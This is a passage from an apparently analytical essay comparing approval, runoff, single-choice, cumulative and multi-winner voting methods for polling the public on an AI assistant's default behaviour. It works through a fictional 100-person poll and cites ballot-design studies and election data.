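Partial lists suit approval voting better than the other ballots. A participant can say whether she accepts a statement without seeing the rest of the list, but her first choice among ten statements might be her fortieth among 197. Cumulative voting has the same problem as ranking, because a participant with ten points can give more to each statement she likes when her list has few of them. For a single default with three or four candidates, partial lists are unnecessary, and the organiser can show everyone the whole list in random order.

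### Wording the approval question

*A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) criticises approval voting for giving voters "no obvious principle" for where to draw the line between yes and no. In practice, where they draw it depends largely on how the question is worded. Suppose a participant voting on the meat question thinks *all sides* is good, could put up with *own view*, and finds *decline* unacceptable. She marks two replies if the organiser asks which are acceptable, but only one if the organiser asks which are good.

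"Better than the present default" gives everyone the same point of comparison, and she would again mark two. But someone who is happy with *decline* couldn't mark anything, because *decline* is the present default and can't be better than itself. That question measures how much people want change, and the organiser would need a second question to find out how many people accept the present default.

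Researchers haven't agreed on a wording either. *The Responsiveness of Approval Voting to Political Circumstances* (Niemi and Bartels, 1984) lists the questions that early studies used to reconstruct approval votes in American elections. Some were about which candidates people found acceptable, another was about whom they "would consider voting for", and another was about whose nomination they could support. A voter could easily answer these differently.

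French polling from 2007 shows how much the wording of a question can matter. A month before the presidential election, the polling firm BVA asked about each candidate separately, so people could say yes to several. When it asked whom they personally wished to see win, Ségolène Royal led with 36 percent, ahead of Nicolas Sarkozy with 30 and François Bayrou with 28. When it asked who would make a good president, Bayrou had 60 percent, Sarkozy 59 and Royal 49. Bayrou's one-point lead over Sarkozy means little, but Royal went from eight points ahead of Bayrou to eleven behind. If these had been approval ballots, the wording would have decided which of the two finished ahead.

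Asking people which replies they reject isn't a safe substitute for asking which they approve. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, report experiments in which "approve" was not the opposite of "disapprove", and conclude that two grades are too few. They are critics of approval voting, but a yes-or-no ballot does leave participants no way to show that they merely tolerate a reply.

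The number of winners also seems to affect how many options people mark. In *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (2020), 104 online participants voted in a game that paid them when certain candidates won. When there was one winner, 58 percent of ballots had two or three marks, and when there were three winners, 62 percent had exactly three.

Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design for proportional representation* (2026) describes a similar pattern among 11 people in Connecticut and Pennsylvania. They were told on their approval ballot that they could vote for as many candidates as they approved of, and that three would be elected. Nine of them marked exactly three. One participant worried that officials would disqualify a ballot with more. Eleven people are too few to estimate how common this misunderstanding is, but it is plausible. In a poll to choose one default, the same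 misunderstanding would lead people to mark only their favourite.

Fairstein and colleagues tested a more precise threshold for approval. They told some participants to imagine dividing 100 points among the projects and to approve every project that would get more than a set number. This gives every approval the same meaning, but people took longer to vote and felt that it captured their preferences less well than approving up to five projects.

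Plain instructions probably help more. In a US study behind *Ballot B*, published by the national standards agency NIST, 45 people voted on two electronic ballots that differed only in the wording and presentation of the instructions. They voted more accurately with the plain-language version, and 37 preferred it. Participants in the Center for Civic Design's sessions also mostly wanted more than the shortest instructions. On the cumulative ballot, they preferred the version that stated that they could give several votes to one candidate and didn't have to use all three.

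The Center for Civic Design's *Ballot design research* (2025) describes a round of research with 24 New Yorkers in which one participant asked, "Approve of what?" When the center later tried an approval ballot with separate yes and no columns, people wondered whether they had to fill in both and what a blank would mean.

For a poll that measures breadth by acceptance share, the instruction could be: "Mark every reply you could live with as the assistant's normal behaviour. You may mark one, several or all of them. A blank counts as no." A developer could test how much the wording matters by randomly splitting a pilot sample in half and giving each half a different version.

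### Which ballots people prefer

Yang and colleagues had 180 Zurich students vote on 24 fictional city projects, most of them adapted from real proposals. All the students used six ballots in the same order, rated the ballots, and then ranked them by how strongly they would recommend each one to a city.

| Ballot | Average rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Rank five projects | 2.31 |
| Choose five, then spread ten points among them | 2.36 |
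| Spread ten points over any projects | 3.11 |
| Approve exactly five | 3.93 |
| Spread five points over any projects | 4.38 |
| Approve any number | 4.93 |

Yang and colleagues call ranking five projects "a clear favourite", but its lead over choosing five and spreading ten points is far too small to be statistically significant. Students found approving any number of projects the easiest ballot to use but recommended it least. Their main complaint was that they couldn't show which projects mattered most to them, and 38 of them mentioned feeling overwhelmed. How well a ballot captured their preferences strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while ease of use made almost no difference. Students found spreading five points the hardest ballot to use, and many thought five points were too few.

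Fairstein and colleagues reached a different result with about 1,800 online workers, each of whom used only one of six ballots. Approving up to five projects gave voters the best experience. They spent the least time learning and using this ballot, and rated it easier than every other format except dividing 100 points, where the difference wasn't significant. They also gave it the highest score for capturing their preferences, even though it collects less information than a full ranking. People who divided 100 points were the most likely to fail questions about their own vote.

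Wellings, Banaie Heravan and colleagues (2023), in *Fair and Inclusive Participatory Budgeting*, compared cumulative voting with ranking. They also built an interface for quadratic voting, in which each extra vote for the same option takes more points than the last, but didn't test it on voters. Of the 90 students they invited, 27 responded, and 75 percent of those who answered the question about which method they preferred chose cumulative voting. Students rated cumulative voting 7.63 out of ten for expressing their preferences and ranking 6.06. The researchers call this difference significant, but a p-value of 0.15 isn't significant by the usual standard.

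The comparison also slightly favored cumulative voting, because its ballot had bars at the top and side of the screen to help students keep track, while the ranking ballot had only the side bar. When Wellings and colleagues asked which layout was most helpful, 68 percent chose both bars and 6 percent chose the side bar alone. Some students may have preferred cumulative voting because of its better layout.

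The main difference between Yang's Zurich study and Fairstein's is that Yang's participants used several kinds of ballot, while each of Fairstein's used only one. A student who has just ranked five projects knows that a plain approval mark doesn't show which projects they prefer most. Someone who has seen only an approval ballot has less reason to miss that information, and Fairstein and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the approval ballot's high score. Yang's design is better for learning which ballot people would choose if they knew the alternatives. But a developer's poll would normally give each person one ballot, so Fairstein's ratings are probably the better guide to how participants would feel about it.

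The ballots weren't the same either. Yang's students ranked five projects and had five or ten points to spend, while Fairstein's participants ranked all 10 or 20 projects and had 100 points. Fairstein's participants also had no ballot that let them approve as many projects as they liked. In both studies, the best-liked ballots asked people to pick out about five options. Yang's fixed ballot order makes this finding less certain, because students used the unlimited ballot first, when the projects were still new to them, and 164 of the 180 had never heard of participatory budgeting. But later ballots weren't rated easier, so practice probably doesn't explain the whole result.

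A limit of five marks makes breadth hard to measure. With no limit, Yang's students marked 10.6 of the 24 projects on average, so a limit of five would discard more than half of their marks. An unmarked option could then be unacceptable to the voter or just their sixth choice, so the organiser couldn't calculate an acceptance share from the ballots.

A ballot with only three or four replies, as in the meat question, doesn't need a cap on approvals, and letting people approve any number is unlikely to overwhelm them. Some of the complaints from Zurich would therefore matter less in a poll about a single default, though the complaint that approval doesn't let people show what matters most would still apply. Residents choosing city projects also expect several to win and often favour their own district, whereas a poll about a default has one winner and no districts to favour. None of the three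 studies asked about an assistant's behaviour, and a ballot that people enjoy using won't necessarily produce a broader result.

If the list is short, the organiser can collect both rankings and approvals. Participants rank all the replies and then draw a line under the last one they could live with. The organiser counts the replies above the line as approvals and can use the full ranking for a runoff or the veto test. However, ranking first may change where people draw the line. In the Center for Civic Design's later sessions, people who had already seen the ranking ballot tended to fill in the cumulative one differently from those who hadn't. The organiser could check for this by giving some randomly chosen participants a plain approval ballot instead.

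## One poll of 100 people counted under each method

Suppose a developer asks 100 people how its assistant should answer contested moral questions by default. They choose among the three options from the meat question and a new one:

- A: state a view (*own view*).
- B: decline to take sides (*decline*).
- C: set out the main positions fairly (*all sides*).
- D: answer from the user's own tradition, so that a Buddhist gets an answer based on Buddhist teaching.

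Everyone ranks all four and then draws a line under the last one they could live with.

| People | Ranking, best first | Accept |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | A, C, B, D | A and C |
| 30 | B, C, D, A | B and C |
| 10 | C, B, A, D | C |
| 26 | D, C, B, A | D |

The poll is fictional, with numbers chosen so that the methods give different results. All 100 people put C first or second, but only ten put it first, which makes it a compromise option. D's supporters rank C second but don't find it acceptable. A has the most first places (34) and the most last places (56).

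### One winner

In a single-choice vote, A wins with 34 votes, ahead of B with 30, D with 26 and C with 10. But A would lose a two-way vote against any other option, because 66 people prefer B to A, 66 prefer C to A, and 56 prefer D to A. *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* (2025) lists this kind of result among the known failures of single choice. Barring ties, a runoff can't produce this kind of result, because the winner has to beat another option in the last round.

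The runoff takes three rounds:

| Round | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | 30 | 10 | 26 |
| 2 | 34 | 40 | out | 26 |
| 3 | 34 | 66 | out | out |

C has the fewest first places and drops out, and its ten ballots move to B. D drops out next. Its 26 ballots list C second, but C is already out, so they also move to B, and B beats A by 66 to 34. Of those 66 people, 36 don't accept B and only prefer it to A.

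C would have beaten A by 66 to 34, B by 70 to 30 and D by 74 to 26 in two-way votes. The same ranked ballots would elect C under some other counting methods, such as the Borda count, which here gives three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. C gets 210 points, B 170, A 112 and D 108. The runoff does not elect C because it counts a voter's second choice only after their first choice has been eliminated.

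Morton (2025), in *The Australian Vote*, finds this kind of result defensible. In Morton's very similar example, 40, 35 and 25 percent of voters have different favourites but all rank the same compromise candidate second, and the runoff eliminates that candidate immediately. Morton argues that the runoff is meant to reward being many people's first choice as well as comparing well with rivals. This argument seems stronger for a mayor, who needs committed supporters to govern, than for an assistant's default, which people mostly only have to tolerate.

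In an approval vote, C wins with 74 marks, ahead of A with 34, B with 30 and D with 26. C would still win if only 25 of the 64 people who accept it but prefer A or B marked C.

Under cumulative voting, the result depends on how people divide their points. Suppose each person has ten points, and A's and B's supporters give most of them to their favourite and the rest to C, while C's and D's supporters give all ten to their favourite.

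| Points A's and B's supporters give their favourite | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 238 | 210 | 292 | 260 | C |
| 8 | 272 | 240 | 228 | 260 | A |
| 10 | 340 | 300 | 100 | 260 | A |

Moving one point per person drops C from first place to last, although nobody has changed how they rank the options or which ones they accept. If everyone had 100 points and A's and B's supporters each gave 76 to their favourite, even D would win, with 2,600 points to A's 2,584, C's 2,536 and B's 2,280.

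Like Ben in the three-voter example, B's supporters end up with their last choice when the split is eight and two. If each had given C four points instead of two, C would have won by 288 to 272. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* describes this problem of wasted votes, in which points given to an option that can't win don't affect the contest between the options that can. In a real poll, though, B's supporters wouldn't know the other totals when they voted.

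### How broad each winner is

| Option | Elected by | Acceptance share | Last places | Critical epsilon | Veto test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | single choice; cumulative (8 points on favourite) | 34% | 56 | 0.31 | fails |
| B | runoff | 30% | 0 | 0 | passes |
| C | approval; cumulative (7 points on favourite) | 74% | 0 | 0 | passes |
| D | cumulative (76 of 100 points on favourite) | 26% | 44 | 0.24 | fails |

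Approval voting was bound to come out best on acceptance share, but the proportional veto test gives it no such advantage.

A fails that test because 56 people rank it last, and with four options, more than 25 last places are enough to block an option. 44 people rank D last, so it fails too, but the strongest objection to D comes from the 74 people outside its own camp. They all prefer both B and C to D, which gives an excess of 0.74 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.24.

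B passes narrowly. Seventy of the 100 people prefer C to B, but C is only a quarter of the list, and 0.70 + 0.25 is 0.95, just under 1. B would have failed if six more of the 100 had preferred C.

Fewer people accept B, the runoff's winner, than accept A, the option it defeated. B still looks sound on the veto test, since nobody ranks it last, but that test uses only rankings and so doesn't reflect that 70 people find B unacceptable.

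Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, looked for this kind of conflict in 319 polls from OpenAI's CoVal data, each with four possible responses to a prompt. They compared a threshold, acceptance by at least half of the participants, with a version of the veto test in which people can't help block a response they accept. In 52 polls, the veto test passed at least one response that fewer than half accepted. In 50 polls, the threshold passed at least one response that the veto test blocked. The conflict therefore occurs in real polls as well as invented examples, although these figures may overstate how much people accepted, because flagging a response as unacceptable was optional.

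The suggested remedy is to measure a blocking group against the number of people who accept the option, instead of against the whole electorate. This makes an option that few people accept easier to block. In the poll of 100, the 70 people who prefer C to B outnumber the 30 who accept B by more than two to one, so they can block B. A and D also fail, which leaves only C.

Chooi and colleagues also found that runoff winners came closer to passing the veto test than single-choice winners did. They had a language model play 100 voters with different backgrounds, who ranked 100 statements on each of six political topics. Each voting method then chose a statement using a sample of 20 voters and 20 statements. The average critical epsilon was between 0.005 and 0.023 for the runoff, depending on the topic, and between 0.013 and 0.087 for single choice. On all six topics, single choice did worse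 than picking a statement at random. The Borda count did better than both the runoff and single choice.

Group spread is harder to apply, because the poll doesn't record anyone's age, sex or religion. If the organiser treats the four blocs as groups, every option has at least one group in which nobody accepts it. On the formula that Polis uses, C scores 0.03 and the others less than 0.0001, all far below the 0.72 or so that a statement needed to get onto the public's list in Anthropic's exercise. C is the broadest of the four options, but a quarter of the participants can't accept it.

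### Two winners

Now suppose the developer wants to offer two styles of answer and let users switch between them. Coverage suits a menu like this.

Top-k approval takes the two options with the most marks, C and A. Together they cover 74 percent of the participants, the same as C alone, because everyone who accepts A accepts C.

Proportional approval voting (PAV) scores each pair as a whole. A participant who accepts only one option in the pair adds 1 to the pair's score, and one who accepts both adds 1½. For A and C, the 34 people who accept both add 51, and the 40 who accept only C add 40, for a total of 91.

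| Pair | Total approval marks | PAV score | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 64 | 64 | 64% |
| A and C | 108 | 91 | 74% |
| A and D | 60 | 60 | 60% |
| B and C | 104 | 89 | 74% |
| B and D | 56 | 56 | 56% |
| C and D | 100 | 100 | 100% |

C and D win under PAV, and every voter accepts at least one of them. *Beyond the Limits of Welfarism* (2026) treats top-k approval, PAV and a rule that maximises coverage as members of one family. A voter's second accepted option counts in full under top-k approval, half under PAV, and not at all under the coverage rule. In this poll, A and C would beat C and D only if that second option counted for more than 0.76, so PAV isn't close to choosing A and C.

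PAV doesn't always maximise coverage. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2020) gives an example in which 66 voters accept *a*, *b* and *c*, 33 accept only *d*, and one accepts only *e*. With three places to fill, top-k approval picks *a*, *b* and *c*, which leaves 34 people without an option they accept. The coverage rule can pick *a*, *d* and *e*, which gives one of the three places to an option only one person accepts. PAV picks *d* and two of the large group's options, which leaves out only the voter who accepts *e*.

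The single transferable vote (STV) uses the rankings. An option needs a quota of votes, usually the Droop quota:

*quota = votes ÷ (places + 1), rounded down, + 1*

With 100 votes and two places, the quota is 34. A has 34 first-choice votes, so it wins a place with no surplus to pass on. C then drops out and its ten ballots go to B, which reaches 40 and wins the second place. A and B cover 64 percent of voters. A single-choice vote would have produced the same pair if the two most-named options won.

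Cumulative voting again depends on how people divide their points:

| Method | Winners | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k approval | C and A | 74% |
| PAV | C and D | 100% |
| STV | A and B | 64% |
| Cumulative, 7 points on favourite | C and D | 100% |
| Cumulative, 8 points on favourite | A and D | 60% |

D wins a place in both cumulative counts because its 26 supporters put all their points on it. Where each of the other voters puts one point determines whether the pair covers everyone or has the lowest coverage in the table.

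Full coverage is a weaker result if both winners will shape every reply, because the 74 people who don't accept D could no longer avoid it. Aziz and colleagues find a set that passes their version of the veto test by reversing every ranking and using STV to choose which options to leave out. On the reversed ballots, A has 56 first places and D has 44. Both exceed the quota, so the count leaves out A and D and keeps B and C. None of the methods in the table chose this pair. It covers only 74 percent, but nobody ranks either option last, and an assistant could follow both by setting out the positions and then declining to pick one.

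### When the methods agree

A change in first choices is enough to make all four single-winner methods agree. Suppose 24 of A's supporters and 20 of B's swap their first two choices, so that they rank C first. They still accept the same options, and on the cumulative ballot they give most of their points to C and the rest to their old favourite.

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice | 10 | 10 | 54 | 26 |
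| Approval | 34 | 30 | 74 | 26 |
| Cumulative, 7 points on favourite | 142 | 130 | 468 | 260 |
| Cumulative, 8 points on favourite | 128 | 120 | 492 | 260 |

C wins every count, and the runoff ends in the first round.

The methods no longer agree when there are two winners. Top-k approval still picks C and A, and PAV still picks C and D, because voters accept the same options as before. Cumulative voting also picks C and D. Under STV, C has 20 votes more than it needs, and these pass to its voters' second choices. That leaves D with 26 votes, B with about 21 and A with about 19. A drops out, all its votes go to B, and B takes second place with 40. The method can therefore matter to a developer choosing several values even when one option is the clear favourite.

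Several features of opinion determine whether the methods agree:

- If one option has a majority of first places, single choice and the runoff both elect it. Approval voting agrees unless another option has at least as many marks, and cumulative voting agrees if the majority puts enough of its points there.
- If people mark, rank or give points to only their favourite, all four methods become a single-choice vote. In the original poll they would all elect A, which 56 people rank last.
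- If the opponents of the leading option split their first choices among several others, single choice can elect an option that most people would reject in any two-way vote. The other three methods can avoid this, provided that people support more than one option.
- If many people accept a compromise option but few put it first, approval voting tends to elect it, and the runoff may drop it early.
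- If people accept a second option but much prefer their first, approval and cumulative voting can part. An approval mark for the compromise counts in full, but a few points may not be enough.
- If the same people accept the two most popular options, top-k approval serves them twice, while PAV and the coverage rule look for someone new to represent.

A majority of first places also doesn't guarantee a broad winner, since an option that 60 percent of people rank first can still fail the veto test. In *Computing the proportional veto core*, Ianovski and Kondratev (2020) think the majority's favourite may be right for a president, because a rival would struggle to govern against 60 percent of the public, but that a widely tolerable option is better when choosing a time for a meeting everyone should attend.

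Morton proves that an option wins the runoff if it would win every two-way vote and more than a third of voters put it first. Such an option can also win with fewer first places. In the original poll, if eleven of B's supporters swapped their first two choices, C would have only 21 first places but would still win, because B would drop out before C and B's ballots would move to C.

Evidence from public elections suggests that the runoff and two-way votes rarely produce different winners. *BallotRank* (2026) examines 538 ranked elections in the United States and finds that all but two had a candidate who would have won every two-way vote. McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, report that the runoff often elects that candidate. In their simulations, it tends to fail when a centrist has too few first places to survive the first round, and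 weak winners become more likely as voters become more polarised. One exception is the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, where single choice, the runoff and the Borda count all had different winners, according to *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023).

Incomplete ballots may explain part of the agreement. *Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) simulated elections using an American survey of voters' self-described politics. Earlier simulations, which assumed that everyone ranked every candidate, had found that two-way contests elected much more moderate winners than the runoff did. Most of that difference disappeared when the simulated voters behaved more realistically, for instance by ranking only one candidate. If people in a poll rank all four options, the methods may therefore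 disagree more often than they do in public elections.

*Proportionality in Practice* (2025) compares five methods of electing several winners on real ranked ballots and finds that most pairs choose the same winners in a majority of elections. When two methods give different results, they often differ by only one candidate. None of the five uses approval or cumulative ballots, however, so this doesn't show how often PAV would agree with STV.

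Polls about an assistant may also differ from elections in who puts the compromise on the ballot. Election candidates usually run because some people want them to win, whereas a poll's organiser can write an option like C because it should offend few people. Such an option may well get many second places and few first places, which is when approval voting and the runoff are most likely to disagree.

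## Choosing one default: approval against runoffs and single choice

In the fictional poll of 100 people, C won under approval voting, B won under the runoff and A won under single choice. C was the most widely accepted of the four options, but everyone in the poll marked exactly the options they could accept, which real participants may not do. A developer may also have reasons to prefer an option that fewer people accept.

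The argument for approval voting rests on three premises:

1. People mark every option they can accept.
2. A mark means about the same thing on everyone's ballot.
3. The default should be the option that the most people accept.

If all of these claims are true, the option with the most marks should be the default. We can test the two claims about marking with evidence, but the claim about what the default should be is a value judgement.

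### Majority rule as consent

Prasad (2019) defends that value judgement in *Rational group decision-making*, arguing that majority rule really means choosing the most widely accepted option. Prasad, a political scientist, has also proposed approval voting as a tool for aligning AI with human values, on the grounds that people disagree about values and some method has to combine their views.

With three or more options, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so whichever option wins, a majority would replace it. This is Condorcet's paradox. Prasad avoids it by treating each option as a contract that a voter can sign or refuse. The option with the most signatures wins, and signature totals can't form a cycle.

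Prasad illustrates the difference with three friends ordering a pizza. Two prefer pepperoni to cheese but would happily eat either, and the third will eat only cheese. All three consent to cheese, even though most prefer pepperoni.

Prasad's political example comes from polls of Republican voters that NBC News and the *Wall Street Journal* ran in 2015 and 2016. The pollsters asked voters for their top choice for the presidential nomination and which candidates they would be willing to support. From July 2015, Donald Trump led every poll on top choices, usually with 20 to 30 percent, but he never led on willingness to support. In the last two polls before he secured the nomination, he came last of four and then tied for last of three on that measure. The gap is striking, though candidates would have campaigned differently under approval voting.

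The consent argument also has a gap, because the option with the most approvals may still lack a majority, and then most people haven't consented to the winner. C has 74 percent approval, but leading candidates in real approval votes have often fallen short of half.

In an online discussion of Prasad's work, a voting theorist raised a different objection, that the theory assumes an approval ballot fully expresses what a voter wants. Prasad claims, for instance, that adding an option can't change how approval voting orders the others, but this is true only if nobody changes their existing marks. A voter choosing between *own view* and *all sides* might mark only *own view*, then mark both once *decline* is added, because she likes *decline* least and wants to stop it from winning. Prasad replied that the paper accepts the usual assumptions of voting theory for the sake of argument, and shows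 that even then approval voting is the natural form of majority rule. That is a fair defence of the proof, but a developer still needs to know how people mark real ballots.

### Do people mark everything they can accept?

C's win depends on the 64 supporters of A and B who also approve C as a second option. If 40 of them mark only their first choice instead, C ties with A at 34, and if 41 do, A wins.

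A's supporters have a motive to leave C unmarked, since every mark for C helps it beat A. But even if all 34 of them did so, C would still lead A by 40 to 34. For C to lose, some of B's supporters would also have to leave it unmarked, which would help elect A, their last choice. If B's supporters knew how everyone else was voting, most of them would presumably keep marking C. Without that knowledge, some might mark only B, hoping it could win.

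Approval ballots from France and St. Louis, Missouri, give some idea of how many options people mark. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) describes the French ballots, which come from experiments in 2002 and 2007. Researchers invited people who had just voted for president to fill in a second ballot that didn't count. St. Louis uses approval voting in its city primaries, and the two candidates with the most marks go on to a final election. Reason reports 44,538 ballots and 69,607 marks in the city's 2021 mayoral primary. The 2025 figures come from approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) and *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025).

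| Vote | Candidates | Marks per ballot | Ballots with one mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, president, 2002 (experiment) | 16 | 3.15 | 11% |
| France, president, 2007 (experiment) | 12 | 2.23 | 26% |
| St. Louis, mayor, 2021 | 4 | 1.56 | at least 44% |
| St. Louis, mayor, 2025 | 4 | 1.40 | at least 60% |
| St. Louis, comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 1.23 | 80% |

The "at least" figures follow from the averages, assuming nobody left the race blank. Fargo, North Dakota, also adopted approval voting for city elections, but the state banned the method in 2025.

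Supporters and critics of approval voting can both cite these numbers. In *St. Louis Voters Use New Approval Voting System in March Primary Election*, the Center for Election Science, which campaigns for the method, presents the 2021 average as proof that voters used the extra marks. It also points out that the two leaders had over 57 and 46 percent approval, whereas candidates had won earlier primaries with less than 33 percent. But a sceptic could reply that four in five voters in the 2025 comptroller's race used the ballot as if it were single-choice.

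A low average number of marks per voter doesn't show that people are holding back, though. In the fictional poll, everybody marked every option they could accept, and the average was only 1.64 because 36 people accepted just one. If voters withheld marks only from C, it would lose once the average fell to 1.23. The St. Louis comptroller's race had the same average, so single-mark voting on that scale is plausible, but nobody knows how many of those voters could have accepted a second candidate.

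Data from ranked ballots suggest that many approval voters who mark only one candidate do so for reasons other than strategy. McCune and colleagues cite an analysis of American ranked-choice elections with no strong majority favourite. In the typical three-candidate race, 35 percent of voters ranked only one candidate, and in the typical four-candidate race 34 percent did. They see no real incentive to stop after one name in a runoff, so these voters were probably indifferent, uninformed or in a hurry, as some approval voters must be.

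The comptroller's ballots show a hint of strategic voting, or at least of attachment to the front-runners. In the ballot patterns that Electorama lists, about 60 percent of the people who marked Celeste Metcalf, who finished last, also marked somebody else. Only 33 percent of Donna Baringer's supporters and 24 percent of Darlene Green's, the two leaders, did so. People who expect their favourite to lose have more reason to add a second name. In the poll of 100, C depends on marks from supporters of A and B, the two options with the most first places, and those supporters may be the least inclined to mark a second option.

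Even a few extra marks can change the order of the candidates. Green led Baringer by 12,241 to 11,240 on ballots with a single mark, but adding the remaining fifth of the ballots put Baringer ahead by 16,689 to 16,157. Both went on to the final election, so the change of order had no effect.

### Does a mark mean the same thing to everyone?

Clear instructions should reduce the difference between voters who approve only the options they like and voters who approve any option they can tolerate, but the French experiments suggest that some difference would remain.

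In 2007, Baujard and Igersheim asked participants to circle the candidates they approved of and, on the same sheet, to grade every candidate 2, 1 or 0. The researchers intended a 1 to mean "acceptable". 120 people circled nobody, but only 45 left the grades blank. A significant share of the 120 gave a few candidates a 1 and nobody a 2. These participants seem to have found some candidates acceptable without being willing to approve of them.

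The choice of scale can also change a candidate's rank. In an experiment during the 2012 presidential election, participants used both an approval ballot and one of three grading scales. The far-right candidate Marine Le Pen ranked fifth on approval and fifth when grades ran from 0 to 2, but eighth when they ran from −1 to +1. These two grading scales are equivalent in theory, because each has three steps. Baujard, Gavrel and colleagues (2017), in *How voters use grade scales in evaluative voting*, attribute such differences partly to the symbolic power of a negative grade, which affects some candidates more than others.

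In the poll of 100, C's total can depend heavily on how many options people mark. Everyone ranks C first or second. If they all marked only their favourite, C would get ten marks and come last. If they all marked their top two, C would get 100, even though the rankings hadn't changed. C actually gets 74 because D's 26 supporters mark only D, while everyone else whose second choice is C marks C as well. The organiser can't tell from the ballots whether D's supporters object to C or just have higher standards.

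If strict and lenient markers are spread evenly among the supporters of every option, their differences should mostly cancel out. Differences between groups, which could come from culture, language or how people use surveys, could skew the result. A developer that polls people in many countries, as OpenAI did, should check before counting the votes whether participants in some countries mark far fewer options than those in others.

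### When the most accepted option has one-sided support

Suppose that everyone marks honestly and applies the same standard. The most accepted option can still be one that a large group rejects. Take a group of 60 people and a group of 40, voting on two options:

| Option | Accept, group of 60 | Accept, group of 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Y | 18 | 40 | 58 |

X wins under approval voting by two approvals, although nobody in the smaller group approves of it. Thirty percent of the larger group and everyone in the smaller group approve of Y, so Y does better on both versions of group spread.

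A single-choice vote or a runoff wouldn't help here, because X wins both if the 60 all rank it first. X would still win both if all 60 also accepted Y, whereas approval voting would switch to Y as soon as three more of them did. So approval voting can miss a broader option, but its result can also reflect a change of opinion that wouldn't affect the other two methods.

The proportional veto test doesn't favor Y either. With only two options, a group needs more than half of the voters to block one, so the 60 can block Y but the 40 can't block X. Anyone who thinks Y should win has to argue for group spread as the standard and accept a default that 42 people reject over one that 40 people reject. That seems reasonable if the 40 share a religion or a language and would lose on question after question, but it is harder to defend if the two groups are just the two sides of this one vote.

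An organiser who wants an option with support across groups can set a minimum before the poll, such as approval by a quarter of every group, and choose the option with the most approvals among those that meet it. In this example, that rule would select Y.

### Giving flexible voters more protection

Halpern and colleagues' veto principle for approval ballots protects flexible voters without requiring the organiser to define groups. Someone who approves three of four options, but not the winner, has a stronger complaint than someone who approves only one, because any of three options would have satisfied her.

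Suppose each member of a group approves at least a fraction *s* of the options. The strongest guarantee possible under any voting rule is that at least one member approves the winner if the group is larger than 1 − *s* of the electorate. If each member approves at least three quarters of the options, for example, the guarantee covers groups larger than a quarter of the electorate.

The most-approved option doesn't always honour that promise. Add two more options, Z and W, to the example, and suppose that the 40 people accept both of them as well as Y:

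| People | Accept |
|---|---|
| 42 | X |
| 18 | X and Y |
| 40 | Y, Z and W |

X still wins the approval vote with 60 approvals, although none of the other 40 voters accept it. Those 40 make up more than a quarter of the voters, and each accepts three quarters of the list. A group this flexible must make up more than 1/(1 + ¾), or about 57 percent, of the voters before approval voting guarantees that at least one member accepts the winner.

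The rule that Halpern and colleagues found to keep this promise at every level of flexibility weights each mark as follows:

*weight of a mark = 1 ÷ (1 − fraction of the options that the voter marks)*

A voter who marks one of the four options gives it 4/3 points. A voter who marks two gives each 2 points, and one who marks three gives each 4. The organiser ignores ballots with all four marked, since these can't change the order. X now gets 92 points and Y gets 196, so Y wins.

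The proof counts penalty points instead, which each person splits equally among the options they *don't* mark. With four options, someone who marks one gives 4/3 points to each of the other three, and someone who marks three gives 4 points to the one that is left. Either way, a person hands out four points, so 100 voters give the options an average of at most 100 points each. The winner has the fewest points, so it also has at most 100. If a group of people who each mark at least three options all reject the winner, each gives it 4 points, so there can be at most 25 of them. The same reasoning works for lists of any length, and Halpern and colleagues prove that no other way of weighting ballots by flexibility achieves this for every *s*.

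In the poll of 100, the most-approved option, C, meets the principle. The 64 supporters of A and B make up more than half of the voters, and each accepts half the list, so the principle requires that at least one of them accept the winner. All of them accept C. The principle rules out only D, which none of them accept, so it is a weak safeguard when there are four options and few marks per ballot.

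Voters can also seem flexible only because of which options are listed. Halpern and colleagues describe an election in which one party runs 20 candidates and another runs two. Supporters of the larger party will approve more names without being more open-minded, and the ordinary approval winner may be the better choice. Likewise, if Y, Z and W were three wordings of the same reply, the 40 would be no more flexible than anyone else. The weights also give participants a reason to mark options that have no chance of winning, because doing so makes their other marks count for more. Halpern and colleagues see an advantage in encouraging people to approve more options, but this could make the marks a less accurate record of what people accept. A developer can sensibly use the weighted count to check the approval winner if it merges near-duplicates first.

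### Why runoffs remove compromises, and what they offer in return

The runoff eliminated C before any second choices could count for it. Any compromise between two popular options faces the same risk, because people on either side rank their own favourite first.

Alaska's special election for the US House of Representatives in August 2022 followed this pattern. According to McCune and colleagues, Nick Begich, who was politically to the right of Mary Peltola and to the left of Sarah Palin, would have beaten either of them in a two-way vote. But he had the fewest first-choice votes, so the runoff eliminated him, and Peltola then defeated Palin. Approval voting wouldn't necessarily have elected Begich, since the ballots don't show whether voters who ranked him second found him acceptable or only preferred him to the remaining candidate.

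Runoffs ignore a voter's later choices until her earlier ones are eliminated, which hurts compromises but is also the runoff's main attraction, because a later choice can't hurt an earlier one. If one of A's supporters ranks C second, that ranking counts only after A is eliminated, so it can't contribute to A's defeat. On an approval ballot, her vote for C counts immediately and may be the one that defeats A. Runoff voters therefore have less reason to hide their second choice. In Alaska, Palin urged her supporters to rank only her, but just 36 percent did, about the same share as in the other ranked elections that McCune and colleagues cite.

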